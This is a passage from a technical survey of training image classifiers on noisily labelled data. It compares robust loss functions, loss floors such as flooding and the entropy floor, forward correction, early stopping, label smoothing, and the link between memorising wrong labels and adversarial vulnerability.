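Researchers combine these losses with NCE. On CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise, Hu and Ma measured an accuracy of 47.7% for NCE+AGCE and 46.1% for GCE. With correct labels, the accuracies were 69.0% and 64.6%. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) uses an asymmetric form of squared error as the passive term. Its version with NCE (JAL-CE) reached 70.7% with correct labels and 56.3% with 60% noise.

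These guarantees apply to unlimited data and don't prevent overfitting. In Hu and Ma's CIFAR-100 curves from July 2026, NCE+AUL was the combination that, like GCE, improved quickly and then levelled off or declined. At the end of training with 40% asymmetric noise, cross-entropy scored 41.8%, GCE 41.9% and NCE+AUL 38.8%, so the two losses designed to be robust no longer had an advantage over cross-entropy.

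### Learning the trade-off during training

Kurucu and colleagues designed a loss whose setting the network can learn along with its weights. Their fractional classification loss (FCL) is

(−log p)^(1−μ) / Γ(2 − μ) + MAE,

where μ (mu) lies between 0 and 1 and Γ is the gamma function, which here only rescales the first term slightly. The first term is a fractional derivative of cross-entropy, an extension of ordinary derivatives to orders that are not whole numbers. At μ = 0 the loss is cross-entropy plus MAE, and at μ = 1 it is MAE plus a constant.

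Raising μ lowers the first term for implausible labels and raises it for plausible ones. As μ goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the term falls from 4.61 to 2.42 to 1 for a label with p = 0.01, and rises from 0.01 to 0.11 to 1 for a label with p = 0.99. Training can therefore lower the loss by raising μ when many labels look implausible and by lowering it when most look plausible. At μ = 0, a small increase in μ lowers the first term for labels with p below about 0.22 and raises it for the rest.

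Kurucu and colleagues hold μ fixed for five epochs and then update it once per epoch. On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, μ climbed towards 1 from every starting value they tried, although starting at 0 or 0.25 made it rise too slowly and hurt accuracy. With correct labels, μ rose briefly and then fell towards 0. With a learned μ, the model passed 70% validation accuracy after about 15 epochs, compared with 40 for a fixed μ of 1, because the loss began closer to cross-entropy. Training with the learned μ took over a third longer than with cross-entropy.

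Fixed μ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all led to overfitting, because the gradient stays large even for labels the model considers very unlikely. At μ = 0.5, the gradient on the labelled class's score is about 0.27 for a label with p = 0.01 and still 0.19 at p = 0.0001, where the MAE gradient has fallen to 0.0001. An intermediate setting therefore reduces the effect of a wrong label but never removes it.

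### A convex version of GCE

GCE is not convex in the scores, and its small starting gradient makes it slow to learn with many classes. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, derive a convex version, MGCE, by minimising the worst expected loss over a set of data distributions consistent with the training examples. The main practical change is in how scores become probabilities. Ordinary GCE uses softmax for every q, whereas MGCE gives each class the probability

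(1 + (score + φ)/β)^β,

where β is 1/q, a negative bracket counts as zero, and φ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bondugula and colleagues find φ for each input by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. As β grows, the formula becomes softmax and the loss becomes cross-entropy.

With 100 classes and equal scores, MGCE's gradient with respect to the labelled class's score is 0.99, the same as cross-entropy's. Ordinary GCE's is about 0.04 with the same β of 1.4. As these gradients suggest, MGCE learned faster than GCE on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). It also did much better on the first 50 classes of WebVision.

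Because MGCE is convex, its slope cannot shrink as the labelled class's score falls, so a wrong label that the model gives a probability near zero keeps a large gradient. MGCE therefore can't leave wrong labels unfitted as MAE does. Bondugula and colleagues report accuracy at the epoch with the best validation accuracy, so their results don't show whether MGCE goes on to fit the wrong labels.

By that measure, MGCE and GCE performed alike on CIFAR-10, and MGCE was one to two points ahead on CIFAR-100 with noise. MGCE's advantage was clearer in calibration. With 40% noise on CIFAR-100, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 23.5% for MGCE and 37.2% for GCE. Cross-entropy had a gap of only 6.1%, but its accuracy was about ten points lower.

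### Making any loss symmetric by subtraction

In *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-draa and Giguère make a loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all possible labels. They prove that every loss splits in this way into a symmetric part and a part that does not depend on the label, and that the split is unique up to constants. Applied to squared error, the method gives MAE. Applied to cross-entropy, it gives the multi-class unhinged loss,

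−(score of the labelled class) + (average of all scores).

This loss is linear in the scores, so every example's gradient has the same size, whatever probability the network gives its label. Wrong labels keep their full influence, but so do correct labels that the network has already learned, and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones because there are more of them. For the 60/20/20 input, the net push on class A's score is 0.6 − 1/3, or 0.27 upwards, and the scores of B and C are each pushed down by 0.13. These values stay the same throughout training, whereas under cross-entropy an example's gradient shrinks towards zero as the network fits its label.

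Since a linear loss can fall forever, Lemire Paquin and colleagues rescale the scores to a vector of length 1. They prove that the unhinged loss is essentially the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike. To combine it with MAE, which gives up on implausible labels, they propose two mixtures:

- SGCE is GCE with its average over all labels subtracted, and moves from the unhinged loss to MAE as q rises.
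- α-MAE is (1 − α) times the unhinged loss plus αK(1 − p), where this α is a mixing weight unrelated to α-loss.

SGCE and α-MAE are symmetric at every setting. On CIFAR-100 with correct labels, they scored about three points below cross-entropy, while MAE scored only 16.7%. At 60% symmetric noise, α-MAE reached 56.4%, compared with 46.3% for GCE and 29.0% for cross-entropy.

### Building a loss from a function of one probability

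Hu and Ma turn a simple function of one probability into a full loss in two ways. One way, target separation, is to subtract τ times the average loss for the other labels from the loss for the given label. With τ = 1, this equals K/(K − 1) times the symmetrised loss that Lemire Paquin and colleagues designed independently, also in 2026.

With τ = 1, the loss is symmetric whatever the base function. With τ well below 1, the loss can still be asymmetric, but Hu and Ma's guarantee holds only if the slope of the base function doesn't vary too much. With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, 20% of each class's examples keep the true label and 8.9% get each wrong label, so without any subtraction the steepest slope can be at most 2.25 times the shallowest. With τ = 0.3 this limit rises to 2.96, and with τ = 1 there is no limit.

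Binary reduction compares the given label with each other class. It applies a two-class loss to p/(p + r), where p is the given label's probability and r is the other class's, and averages the results. Hu and Ma designed it on the guess that the features a network uses to fit wrong labels also raise the probabilities of unrelated classes. If a wrong label has a probability of 0.01 and an unrelated class rises from 0.001 to 0.01, p/(p + r) falls from 0.91 to 0.5 and the loss increases, which discourages this kind of fitting.

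Their losses BEF and BQF combine both constructions. The base function has a bell-shaped slope in BEF and a quadratic slope in BQF. Neither construction was enough on its own. On CIFAR-100N, target separation alone did poorly throughout training, while weighting both constructions equally worked well.

The next table compares the newer losses with cross-entropy and GCE by percentage accuracy, with correct labels and with 40% symmetric noise. Comparisons are most reliable within a study, because training set-ups differ between studies.

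| Study | Loss | CIFAR-10, correct | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, correct | CIFAR-100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurucu and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 90.7 | 58.0 | 72.9 | 40.7 |
| | GCE | 91.9 | 83.0 | 66.4 | 59.0 |
| | FCL | 91.7 | 86.1 | 70.6 | 59.2 |
| Bondugula and colleagues (best epoch) | Cross-entropy | 90.8 | 77.3 | 64.7 | 42.3 |
| | GCE | 90.6 | 83.8 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| | MGCE | 91.0 | 83.5 | 64.4 | 52.7 |
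| Lemire Paquin and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 93.5 | 69.7 | 77.3 | 47.8 |
| | GCE | 93.5 | 74.3 | 61.4 | 56.4 |
| | SGCE | 93.1 | 87.6 | 74.6 | 63.5 |
| | α-MAE | 92.6 | 88.2 | 74.0 | 65.9 |
| Hu and Ma | Cross-entropy | 90.4 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 40.0 |
| | GCE | 89.3 | 82.3 | 64.6 | 57.5 |
| | BEF | 91.6 | 87.5 | 71.9 | 64.6 |
| | BQF | 91.6 | 87.6 | 71.5 | 64.6 |

FCL beats GCE on CIFAR-100 when the labels are correct, but its advantage almost vanishes at 40% noise. BEF and BQF match cross-entropy on correct labels and beat GCE by about seven points at 40% noise, the best combination in the table. These comparisons use test accuracy, which doesn't directly measure how many wrong labels each network fitted.

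### Human labelling errors

Hu and Ma also tested their losses on the human labels of CIFAR-N, as did Lemire Paquin and colleagues. The two groups obtained almost the same accuracy for the losses they both ran, so their results are easier to compare here. For example, NCE+RCE scored 79.8% in one study and 79.7% in the other on the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N.

| Loss | CIFAR-10N, majority vote (9% wrong) | CIFAR-10N, worst (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100N (40% wrong) |
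|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.1 | 61.8 | 49.7 |
| GCE | 87.3 | 75.3 | 51.6 |
| SCE | 88.5 | 73.7 | 48.5 |
| NCE+RCE | 89.0 | 79.8 | 55.1 |
| JAL-CE | 90.0 | 81.2 | 59.3 |
| SGCE | 90.6 | 78.5 | 56.3 |
| α-MAE | 90.7 | 81.3 | 59.4 |
| BQF | 89.8 | 81.8 | 59.8 |

With majority-vote labels, the best losses come close to the 90.4% that cross-entropy reached on correct labels in Hu and Ma's comparison. On CIFAR-100N, GCE gains only two points over cross-entropy, while the newest losses gain about ten. JAL-CE, α-MAE and BQF are within a point of one another in every column, although they were developed in quite different ways.

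### Where the trade-off remains

When the training labels are correct, newer robust losses lower accuracy much less than earlier ones did. On CIFAR-100, MAE scored about 60 points below cross-entropy and GCE usually 6 to 16 points below, while the newest losses are level with cross-entropy or within about three points of it.

Asymmetric noise is still difficult for many losses. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, Kurucu and colleagues measured accuracies of 75.0% for cross-entropy, 74.8% for GCE and 75.9% for FCL. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that when labels flip only between similar classes, the network can become confident in wrong labels, so a loss that identifies them by their low probability misses them. In Hu and Ma's tests, BQF reached 81.1%, against 73.6% for cross-entropy, and 84.2% after they tuned it for this noise.

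The learning-rate schedule can matter as much as the loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-100 experiments with a learning rate that stayed constant until the last 5% of training, instead of falling gradually. At 60% symmetric noise, GCE's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 58.4% and overtook that of α-MAE, which reached 57.7%. At 40% asymmetric noise, α-MAE rose from 42.0% to 65.0%, while GCE reached 49.0%. A gradual schedule gives the network many epochs at low learning rates, when it probably fits most of the wrong labels. Much of the measured difference between losses may therefore depend on how long that phase lasts.

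Baseline results also vary between studies. On the 50-class part of WebVision, GCE scored 69.9% against 65.5% for cross-entropy in Hu and Ma's study, but 59.4% against 61.2% in Lemire Paquin and colleagues'. The new losses scored well above both baselines in each study, with 72.2% for BEF and 74.0% for SGCE. On Clothing1M, a million web images of clothes, the range was much narrower, from 68.0% for cross-entropy to 70.0% for BEF.

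No loss performs well under 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with BEF falls from 71.9% to 32.8%. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because only about 100 correctly labelled images per class remain.

The final table lists the loss families, and its last two columns give CIFAR-100 accuracy in percentage points above or below cross-entropy in the same study. The results for MAE and FCL come from Kurucu and colleagues, those for the unhinged loss, SGCE and α-MAE from Lemire Paquin and colleagues, those for MGCE from Bondugula and colleagues, and the rest from Hu and Ma.

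| Family | Maximum loss | Symmetric? | Correct labels | 80% symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1 | yes | −61.6 | −5.7 |
| GCE | 1/q | only at q = 1 | −6.9 | +13.0 |
| SCE | none | no | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| NCE alone | 1 | yes | −42.0 | +0.9 |
| Active-passive (NCE+RCE) | finite | yes | −3.5 | +17.8 |
| Asymmetric (NCE+AGCE) | finite | not in general | −2.4 | +17.5 |
| Joint asymmetric (JAL-CE) | finite | no | −0.8 | +15.1 |
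| FCL | none below μ = 1 | only at μ = 1 | −2.3 | +18.1 |
| MGCE | none | no | −0.3 | not tested; +10.3 at 40% |
| Unhinged | below 1 with rescaled scores | yes | −2.6 | +6.2 |
| SGCE | finite with rescaled scores | yes | −2.6 | +16.8 |
| α-MAE | finite with rescaled scores | yes | −3.3 | +15.2 |
| BEF | finite | only at some settings | +0.5 | +25.0 |

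## Keeping the training loss above a floor

The losses in the previous section limit memorisation by changing how much weight each example gets. Another method leaves the loss function alone and stops the average training loss from falling below a chosen value, the loss floor. This value is hard to choose, but the noise rate can guide the choice.

### Flooding

Ishida and colleagues call their version flooding. They replace the training loss J with

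|J − b| + b,

where b is the floor, which they call the flood level. While J is above b, this expression equals J and training proceeds as usual. When J drops below b, the expression equals 2b − J, so a step that lowers it raises J. With b = 0.1, a loss of 0.06 becomes 0.14, and the next step pushes J back up towards 0.1. The change takes one line of code.

In practice J is the average loss of a small batch, so the loss hovers around the floor as some steps lower it and others raise it. Ishida and colleagues expect this to move the network into flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. In their plots, the test loss was lower and flatter at the end of training than when the network first reached the floor. They also prove that, for a fixed classifier, a floor at or below the true risk never makes the training loss a worse estimate of that risk and usually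 makes it a better one. The theorem does not cover which classifier training will find.

They tested flooding on three small, synthetic two-class problems, flipping 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels and choosing b by validation accuracy. The next table gives the average test accuracy over ten runs with 10% of the labels flipped.

| Data | No flooding, last epoch | No flooding, early stopping | Flooding, last epoch |
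|---|---|---|---|
| Two overlapping clouds | 78.4 | 81.1 | 83.6 |
| Spirals | 82.4 | 84.5 | 87.6 |
| Wavy boundary | 78.5 | 83.9 | 85.8 |

Flooding did better than early stopping on all three, even though it ran to the end of training.

On five image datasets with their original labels, the gains were smaller. The best set-up on each dataset used flooding, but the largest gain among these set-ups was about 1.6 points, on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation (88.05% to 89.61%). On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, flooding made no real difference.

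Ishida and colleagues also found that many of the networks with the best b had zero training error, so they fitted every training label even though their training loss stayed positive. The image labels had no added noise, so fitting all of them did little harm.

### The entropy of noisy labels

When some labels are wrong, the floor has a natural value. Toner and Storkey's *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* starts from the fact that nobody can predict random errors. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, no forecaster can call it correctly more than 60% of the time in the long run. Similarly, a network that has not seen a particular noisy label can't know whether that label is wrong.

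The expected cross-entropy on an input is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the shares of its noisy labels. If each label k has share s(k), this lowest value is the entropy of the labels,

−(sum over k of s(k) log s(k)).

Averaging over all inputs gives a lower limit on the noisy population risk that holds for every classifier. To calculate this limit, Toner and Storkey assume that each image has one unambiguous true class. Under symmetric noise at rate η with K classes, the noisy label is then the true class with probability 1 − η and each other class with probability η/(K − 1).

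With 40% noise and two classes, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is

−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673.

With ten classes, the wrong labels spread over nine classes with a share of 0.044 each, and the entropy is

−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.044 = 0.306 + 1.245 = 1.55.

The limit is higher with ten classes because a wrong label is harder to guess. Guessing at random gives a loss of 2.303 with ten classes and 0.693 with two, where even an ideal network improves on guessing by only 0.02.

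These limits apply to new data, and the loss on a training set can differ from them by chance. With 50,000 images, ten classes and 40% noise, an ideal network that had memorised nothing would typically have a training loss within about 0.006 of 1.55. A loss well below this range is strong evidence that the network has fitted wrong labels. Toner and Storkey therefore train with the loss |J − B|, which has the same gradient as flooding, and set B to the entropy.

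The flood levels that Ishida and colleagues chose by validation fit this idea quite well. The next table compares their average choices with the entropy of the flipped labels alone.

| Share of labels flipped | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen b, two overlapping clouds | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Chosen b, spirals | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Chosen b, wavy boundary | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Entropy of the flipped labels | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

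The chosen values rise with the entropy in every row, though they varied considerably between runs. The two clouds have the highest values because the classes overlap, which makes the labels uncertain even before any are flipped.

The floor fixes the average loss but does not determine which labels the network fits. With ten classes and B = 1.55, an ideal network gives the true class a probability of 0.6, and its training error is 40%. But a network that gives every training label a probability of 0.212 and every other class 0.088 has the same training loss and zero training error, because it has memorised all the wrong labels with low confidence. Toner and Storkey acknowledge that many different networks can reach the same floor.

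Ordinary training probably ends up nearer the first network, because networks tend to learn correct labels first and the floor takes effect before they memorise much. The reversed steps may also help. They flip the sign of each example's gradient but keep its size, so with cross-entropy they push hardest against labels that already have low probabilities, which late in training are mostly wrong labels. Toner and Storkey report test accuracy, which doesn't measure how many wrong labels their networks fitted.

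### Forward correction

Forward correction also raises the lowest possible training loss, because it uses the noise rates to convert the network's class probabilities into label probabilities before computing the loss. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, a network that gives "dog" a probability p predicts the label "dog" with probability

0.6p + 0.044(1 − p),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this. With unlimited data and the correct noise rates, the best network predicts the true class with the right confidence.

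The converted probability never exceeds 0.6, so the loss can't fall below −log 0.6 = 0.511. This floor is still far too low to prevent the network from fitting wrong labels. A network that predicts every true class with certainty, but has not seen the labels, has a loss of 0.511 on the 60% of examples with correct labels and a much higher loss on the rest. By fitting the wrong labels as well, it can reduce the loss to 0.511 on every example.

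| 40% symmetric noise | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of an ideal network | 0.673 | 1.55 |
| Lowest training loss with cross-entropy | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest training loss with forward correction | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Lowest training loss with the entropy floor | 0.673 | 1.55 |

Toner and Storkey give the two-class figures. With ten classes, the gap between the lowest training loss forward correction allows and the loss of an ideal network is more than six times as wide, because the entropy of the noisy labels rises with the number of classes while the correction's limit stays at −log 0.6.

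Forward correction weakens the pull of wrong labels, but it hardly slows a network that has already started to fit one. If an image is wrongly labeled "dog" and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.01, the gradient on the dog score is 0.99 with cross-entropy and 0.11 with forward correction. At a probability of 0.5, the two gradients are 0.50 and 0.43.

### Accuracy with the entropy floor

Toner and Storkey trained a ResNet-18 for 120 epochs with several losses, each with and without the floor, and averaged the results over three runs. For losses other than cross-entropy, they set the floor to the expected loss of the best prediction under that loss. The next table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise.

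| Loss | 20% noise | 20%, with floor | 40% noise | 40%, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.9 | 84.5 | 59.9 | 76.0 |
| Forward-corrected cross-entropy | 84.7 | 86.7 | 75.1 | 82.2 |
| GCE | 81.1 | 86.1 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) | 78.2 | 88.9 | 59.0 | 84.7 |

The floor raised accuracy in every row. At 40% noise, SCE did no better than plain cross-entropy without the floor. Adding the floor raised SCE's accuracy by 25.7 points, to slightly below the 86.0% that a combination of normalised cross-entropy and MAE reached in the same comparison without a floor. But on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, that combination scored only 19.1%, while SCE with the floor scored 47.1%. A floor limits memorisation without weakening the gradient at the start of training, so it avoids the underfitting that MAE causes when there are many classes.

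Across their main experiments, the floor improved accuracy in 82% of cases. Some of the exceptions come from uneven noise, but on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, the floor also reduced the accuracy of cross-entropy, SCE, GCE and forward correction by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

### Uneven noise and misjudged noise rates

The entropy depends on both the number of wrong labels and how they are spread across classes. Toner and Storkey prove that, for a given average noise rate, uniform symmetric noise has the highest entropy. If every wrong label for a class goes to one other class, 40% noise has an entropy of 0.673 regardless of the number of classes. A user who knows only the noise rate and assumes symmetric noise will therefore never set the floor below the true entropy, but may set it well above. If the floor is too high, training stops making progress while the network still has correct labels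 to learn.

This happened in their test of asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100, where they moved 40% of the labels to other classes within the same group of five, such as from flatfish to trout. If the four alternatives are equally likely, the entropy is about 1.23, but the formula for symmetric noise with 100 classes gives 2.51. Adding the floor lowered accuracy with cross-entropy from 42.4% to 34.7%. It also lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 45.5% on a version of the character dataset EMNIST in which a linear classifier supplied many of the wrong labels. When they searched nearby floor values, cross-entropy reached 45.9% on CIFAR-100, above its accuracy without a floor. They compared the candidates by clean test accuracy, which somebody with only noisy data could not do.

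GCE and SCE did better. On the same CIFAR-100 task, the floor raised accuracy from 39.4% to 46.5% for GCE and from 43.3% to 50.0% for SCE. Toner and Storkey had expected this, because the floors for these losses depend less on how the errors are spread. With ten classes and 40% noise, the floor for cross-entropy is 1.55 under symmetric noise and 0.673 when each class has a single wrong label, a ratio of 2.3. For GCE with q = 0.4, the setting they used, the floors are 0.90 and 0.58, a ratio of about 1.5.

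Misjudging the noise rate has a similar effect. With ten classes, the correct floor for 40% noise is 1.55, but an estimate of 30% gives 1.27 and an estimate of 50% gives 1.79. Toner and Storkey varied the estimate on CIFAR-10 with SCE and on EMNIST with cross-entropy, both with 40% symmetric noise. Accuracy peaked when the estimate was close to the true rate. Low estimates let the network overfit, and high ones made it underfit. A slight overestimate was often a little better than the exact rate, probably because some images are ambiguous, which makes the true entropy higher than the formula gives. Toner and Storkey warn that the formula may not be adequate in fields such as medical diagnosis, where even correct labels are uncertain.

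### Why exact noise rates don't save forward correction

Better estimates of the noise rates can't fix the poor results of loss corrections, though researchers often blame those results on the difficulty of estimating the transition matrix. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, tested this explanation by giving forward correction the exact matrix and training a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR images for 800 epochs. Clean accuracy peaked early and then fell, and by the end it was no better than with uncorrected cross-entropy.

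This is consistent with forward correction's 15-point advantage over cross-entropy in Toner and Storkey's 120-epoch experiment. Forward correction seems to delay memorisation, so its advantage depends on when training stops.

Feng and colleagues explain the rise and fall by comparing two extremes. In the first, the network has unlimited data and reaches the lowest population risk. Forward correction then recovers the true class probabilities and is perfectly calibrated, while plain cross-entropy learns the probabilities of the noisy labels.

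In the second, the training set contains every possible input exactly once, each with a single noisy label, and the network can fit anything. Each example then has its own separate minimum. For an example with the label "dog", the corrected loss is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the class most likely to produce that label. Under symmetric noise below the usual limit, that class is "dog" itself, so the network memorises the label exactly as it would without the correction. Its expected accuracy is

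(1 − η) × (1 − the average ambiguity of the inputs),

which is 60% for unambiguous images and 40% noise. The network is also fully confident in every prediction, so its calibration error is 40%. Real test images don't appear in the training set, so the formula is only a rough guide to accuracy on them.

With uneven noise, the memorised answer can differ from the given label. The supplement to *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* gives an example with the following noise rates.

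| True class | Labelled "bird" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The label "dog" is more likely for a bird (0.45) than for a dog (0.40), so the corrected loss is lowest when the network classifies every image labelled "dog" as a bird. By the same rule, it classifies every image labelled "cat" as a dog, and it never predicts "cat". If the three classes are equally common, its accuracy is 43.3%, compared with 41.3% for a network that memorises the labels. It classifies more birds correctly but fewer dogs and cats. In practice the network may not reach this solution. Softmax gradients shrink as any probability approaches 1, so a network that has become confident in the given label tends to keep predicting it.

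This account of the collapse is convincing, but part of the explanation for the early peak is less so. Feng and colleagues attribute the peak partly to inputs whose most common label the noise has changed, where only a corrected loss gives the right class. Symmetric noise below the limit doesn't change any input's most common label, so this can't produce a peak in the case for which they prove the collapse. Their gradient analysis explains the peak better, because it shows that forward correction pushes less strongly towards labels to which the network assigns low probability.

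Their third argument is that a noisy label carries less information about the true class than a clean one, whatever the loss. To test this, they increased the number of noisy labels per CIFAR-10 image from one to ten. Forward correction with exact noise rates improved steadily and approached the accuracy of a method trained only on correctly labelled examples, and its probabilities were better calibrated.

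Their remedy limits memorisation without a floor on the loss. They combine forward correction with self-supervised pretraining, which learns features from unlabelled images, and with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. In one version they froze the pretrained features and trained only a linear classifier on top, which can memorise far less. With 90% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, this version scored 82.5%, compared with 42.9% for forward correction alone and 76.0% for DivideMix, a much more elaborate method. At 50% noise, DivideMix scored 94.6% and this version 87.3%.

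The other version also trains the features, and its gains may come more from its added techniques than from the correction. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, it scored 88.8%, while mixup without any correction scored 87.1%. On Clothing1M, a dataset of one million clothing images from the web, it scored 72.2% and mixup scored 71.3%.

### Stopping early

Early stopping also leaves the training loss above zero, but the height of this implicit floor depends on when training ends. Toner chooses the stopping point by accuracy on held-out noisy labels, which requires neither the noise rate nor any correct labels.

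Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, tested the method on ten noisy datasets with six losses each. They stopped training after ten epochs without improvement and went back to the best network. In 93% of the settings, the result matched or beat early stopping on correctly labelled validation data. Their criterion for a match is generous, since the error ranges of three runs only have to overlap. For squared error on one version of EMNIST, stopping on noisy labels gave 53.9%, with a standard deviation of 27.9 points, and stopping on clean labels gave 75.1%, yet these results count as a match.

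Early stopping on noisy validation labels beat training to the end in 75% of the settings. But on CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, training to the end was better for all six losses. Forward correction, for example, scored 89.6% at the end of training and 84.6% with early stopping. Stopping on clean validation labels gave only 85.4%, so errors in the validation labels were not the main problem. The networks probably went ten epochs without improving, which triggered the stop, and would have improved again with more training.

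No theory fully explains the success on asymmetric noise. Toner and Storkey prove that uniform symmetric noise is the only kind for which the lowest noisy error always identifies the classifier with the lowest clean error. In a counterexample, they trained decision trees of increasing depth on data where 42% of the labels had flipped to one other class. The tree with the highest noisy accuracy had a clean accuracy 18 points below the best tree's. For a neural network trained on the same data, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch.

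As the noise rate rose on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, stopping on noisy labels worked as well as stopping on clean ones until the noise was no longer class-preserving, and much worse after that. The method also requires enough data to spare some for validation. Clean accuracy sometimes falls and then rises again in very long training, so stopping at the first peak can miss a later improvement.

### Label smoothing

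Label smoothing changes the network's target. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target probability is 0.91 for the given label and 0.01 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0. Cross-entropy against this target can't fall below the target's entropy, which is 0.50. Label smoothing therefore sets a minimum loss for every example, whereas flooding keeps the average loss of a batch from falling too low.

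A network reaches the smoothing floor by giving every training label a probability of 0.91, so its training error is zero and it has fitted all the wrong labels too. The same is true with stronger smoothing. If the target is 0.6 for the given label and 0.044 for each of the others, the floor is 1.55, which equals the entropy floor for 40% symmetric noise, but a network at that floor still predicts every given label, including the wrong ones.

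The gradient leads to the same conclusion. With smoothing of 0.1, the gradient on the labelled class's score is p − 0.91. For a wrong label with p = 0.01, its size is 0.90, compared with 0.99 for ordinary cross-entropy. Smoothing therefore mainly reduces overconfidence on labels the network has already fitted, and only slightly weakens the gradient from labels it hasn't.

In their work on the entropy floor, Toner and Storkey tested a method similar to label smoothing. It adds a term to cross-entropy that compares the network's probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, with the shares that the noise rate implies. When the network ranks the given label first, the total loss equals twice the cross-entropy against a smoothed label. With 40% noise and ten classes, that smoothed label assigns 0.8 to the given class. When the network ranks another class first, the added term favors that class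 instead, unlike ordinary smoothing.

| Symmetric noise | Cross-entropy | With the added term | With the added term and a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60% | 67.3 | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 76.9 | 84.2 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 59.9 | 58.2 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 35.3 | 43.5 | 54.3 |

The added term helped a great deal by itself on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise it helped only when combined with the floor.

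Mixup also trains on softened labels. A blend of 70% of a cat image and 30% of a dog image has targets of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", so its loss can't fall below 0.61. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, mixup scored 77.9% in Toner and Storkey's comparison, slightly above cross-entropy with the entropy floor. In Feng and colleagues' 2026 comparison, it scored 87.1% with 50% noise, against 79.4% for cross-entropy. Mixup changes the images as well as the labels, so the softened labels may account for only part of these gains.

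## Complete fitting and sensitivity to small input changes

The losses and floors above protect accuracy on unaltered images when some training labels are wrong. Fitting wrong labels can also make a classifier more sensitive to small input changes. Suppose a network has fitted a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". It then predicts "dog" for that photograph and probably for images very close to it. New photographs of cats almost never fall inside this small region, so accuracy on unaltered images hardly changes. But an attacker can shift a nearby cat image into the region.

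### Attacks on networks that fitted wrong labels

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) tested this with a two-class problem built from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to one image or the other, flipped some of the labels, and trained a small network with cross-entropy. They then attacked the network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input in many small steps that raise the loss, and allowed shifts of up to 64/255 per pixel.

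When the Gaussian noise was weak, the examples of each class were nearly identical and the network could not fit the flipped labels. Training error stayed high, but test error and error under attack stayed low. With stronger noise, the examples differed enough for the network to memorise them, and training error fell to zero. Test error then rose with the share of flipped labels, and error under attack rose much faster. At a noise variance of 1, test error stayed close to zero over a range of label noise rates in which error under attack rose sharply.

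They saw the same pattern on the full MNIST dataset with a convolutional network, although test error also grew there. In the two-image problem, most of the successfully altered images lay next to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class in the network's last hidden layer. Far fewer attacks succeeded after 20 training iterations, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, than after 160, when it had also fitted the wrong ones. This is more direct evidence for the mechanism than the error curves, which would also rise if label noise damaged the network in some other way.

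Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked versions of its images, seems to reduce this kind of memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. Ordinary training fitted every label, while adversarial training left 997 examples unfitted, 994 of them from the randomised group. But if the experiment used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of them.

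### A bound for every classifier that fits the noise

Sanyal and colleagues also proved that any classifier that fits noisy labels perfectly is vulnerable, provided much of the data lies in a limited number of dense balls that each contain a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed the need for such balls. Their theorem assumes that

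- there are two classes, and each input has one true class
- the m training examples are independent draws from the data distribution, and each label is flipped with probability η
- the classifier, which can be of any kind, fits every given label
- the attacker can move an input by a distance of up to ρ.

Choose any closed and bounded region of the input space. Let μ be the share of the data inside it, and N the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it. If

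m ≥ (8N/(μη)) × log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker can cause an error on at least μ/4 of all inputs. For example, if 100 balls cover all the data and 10% of the labels are wrong, about 66,000 training examples guarantee an adversarial error of at least 25% with 95% probability.

The proof has four steps:

1. Keep only the class that is more common in the region, which accounts for at least half of the data there.
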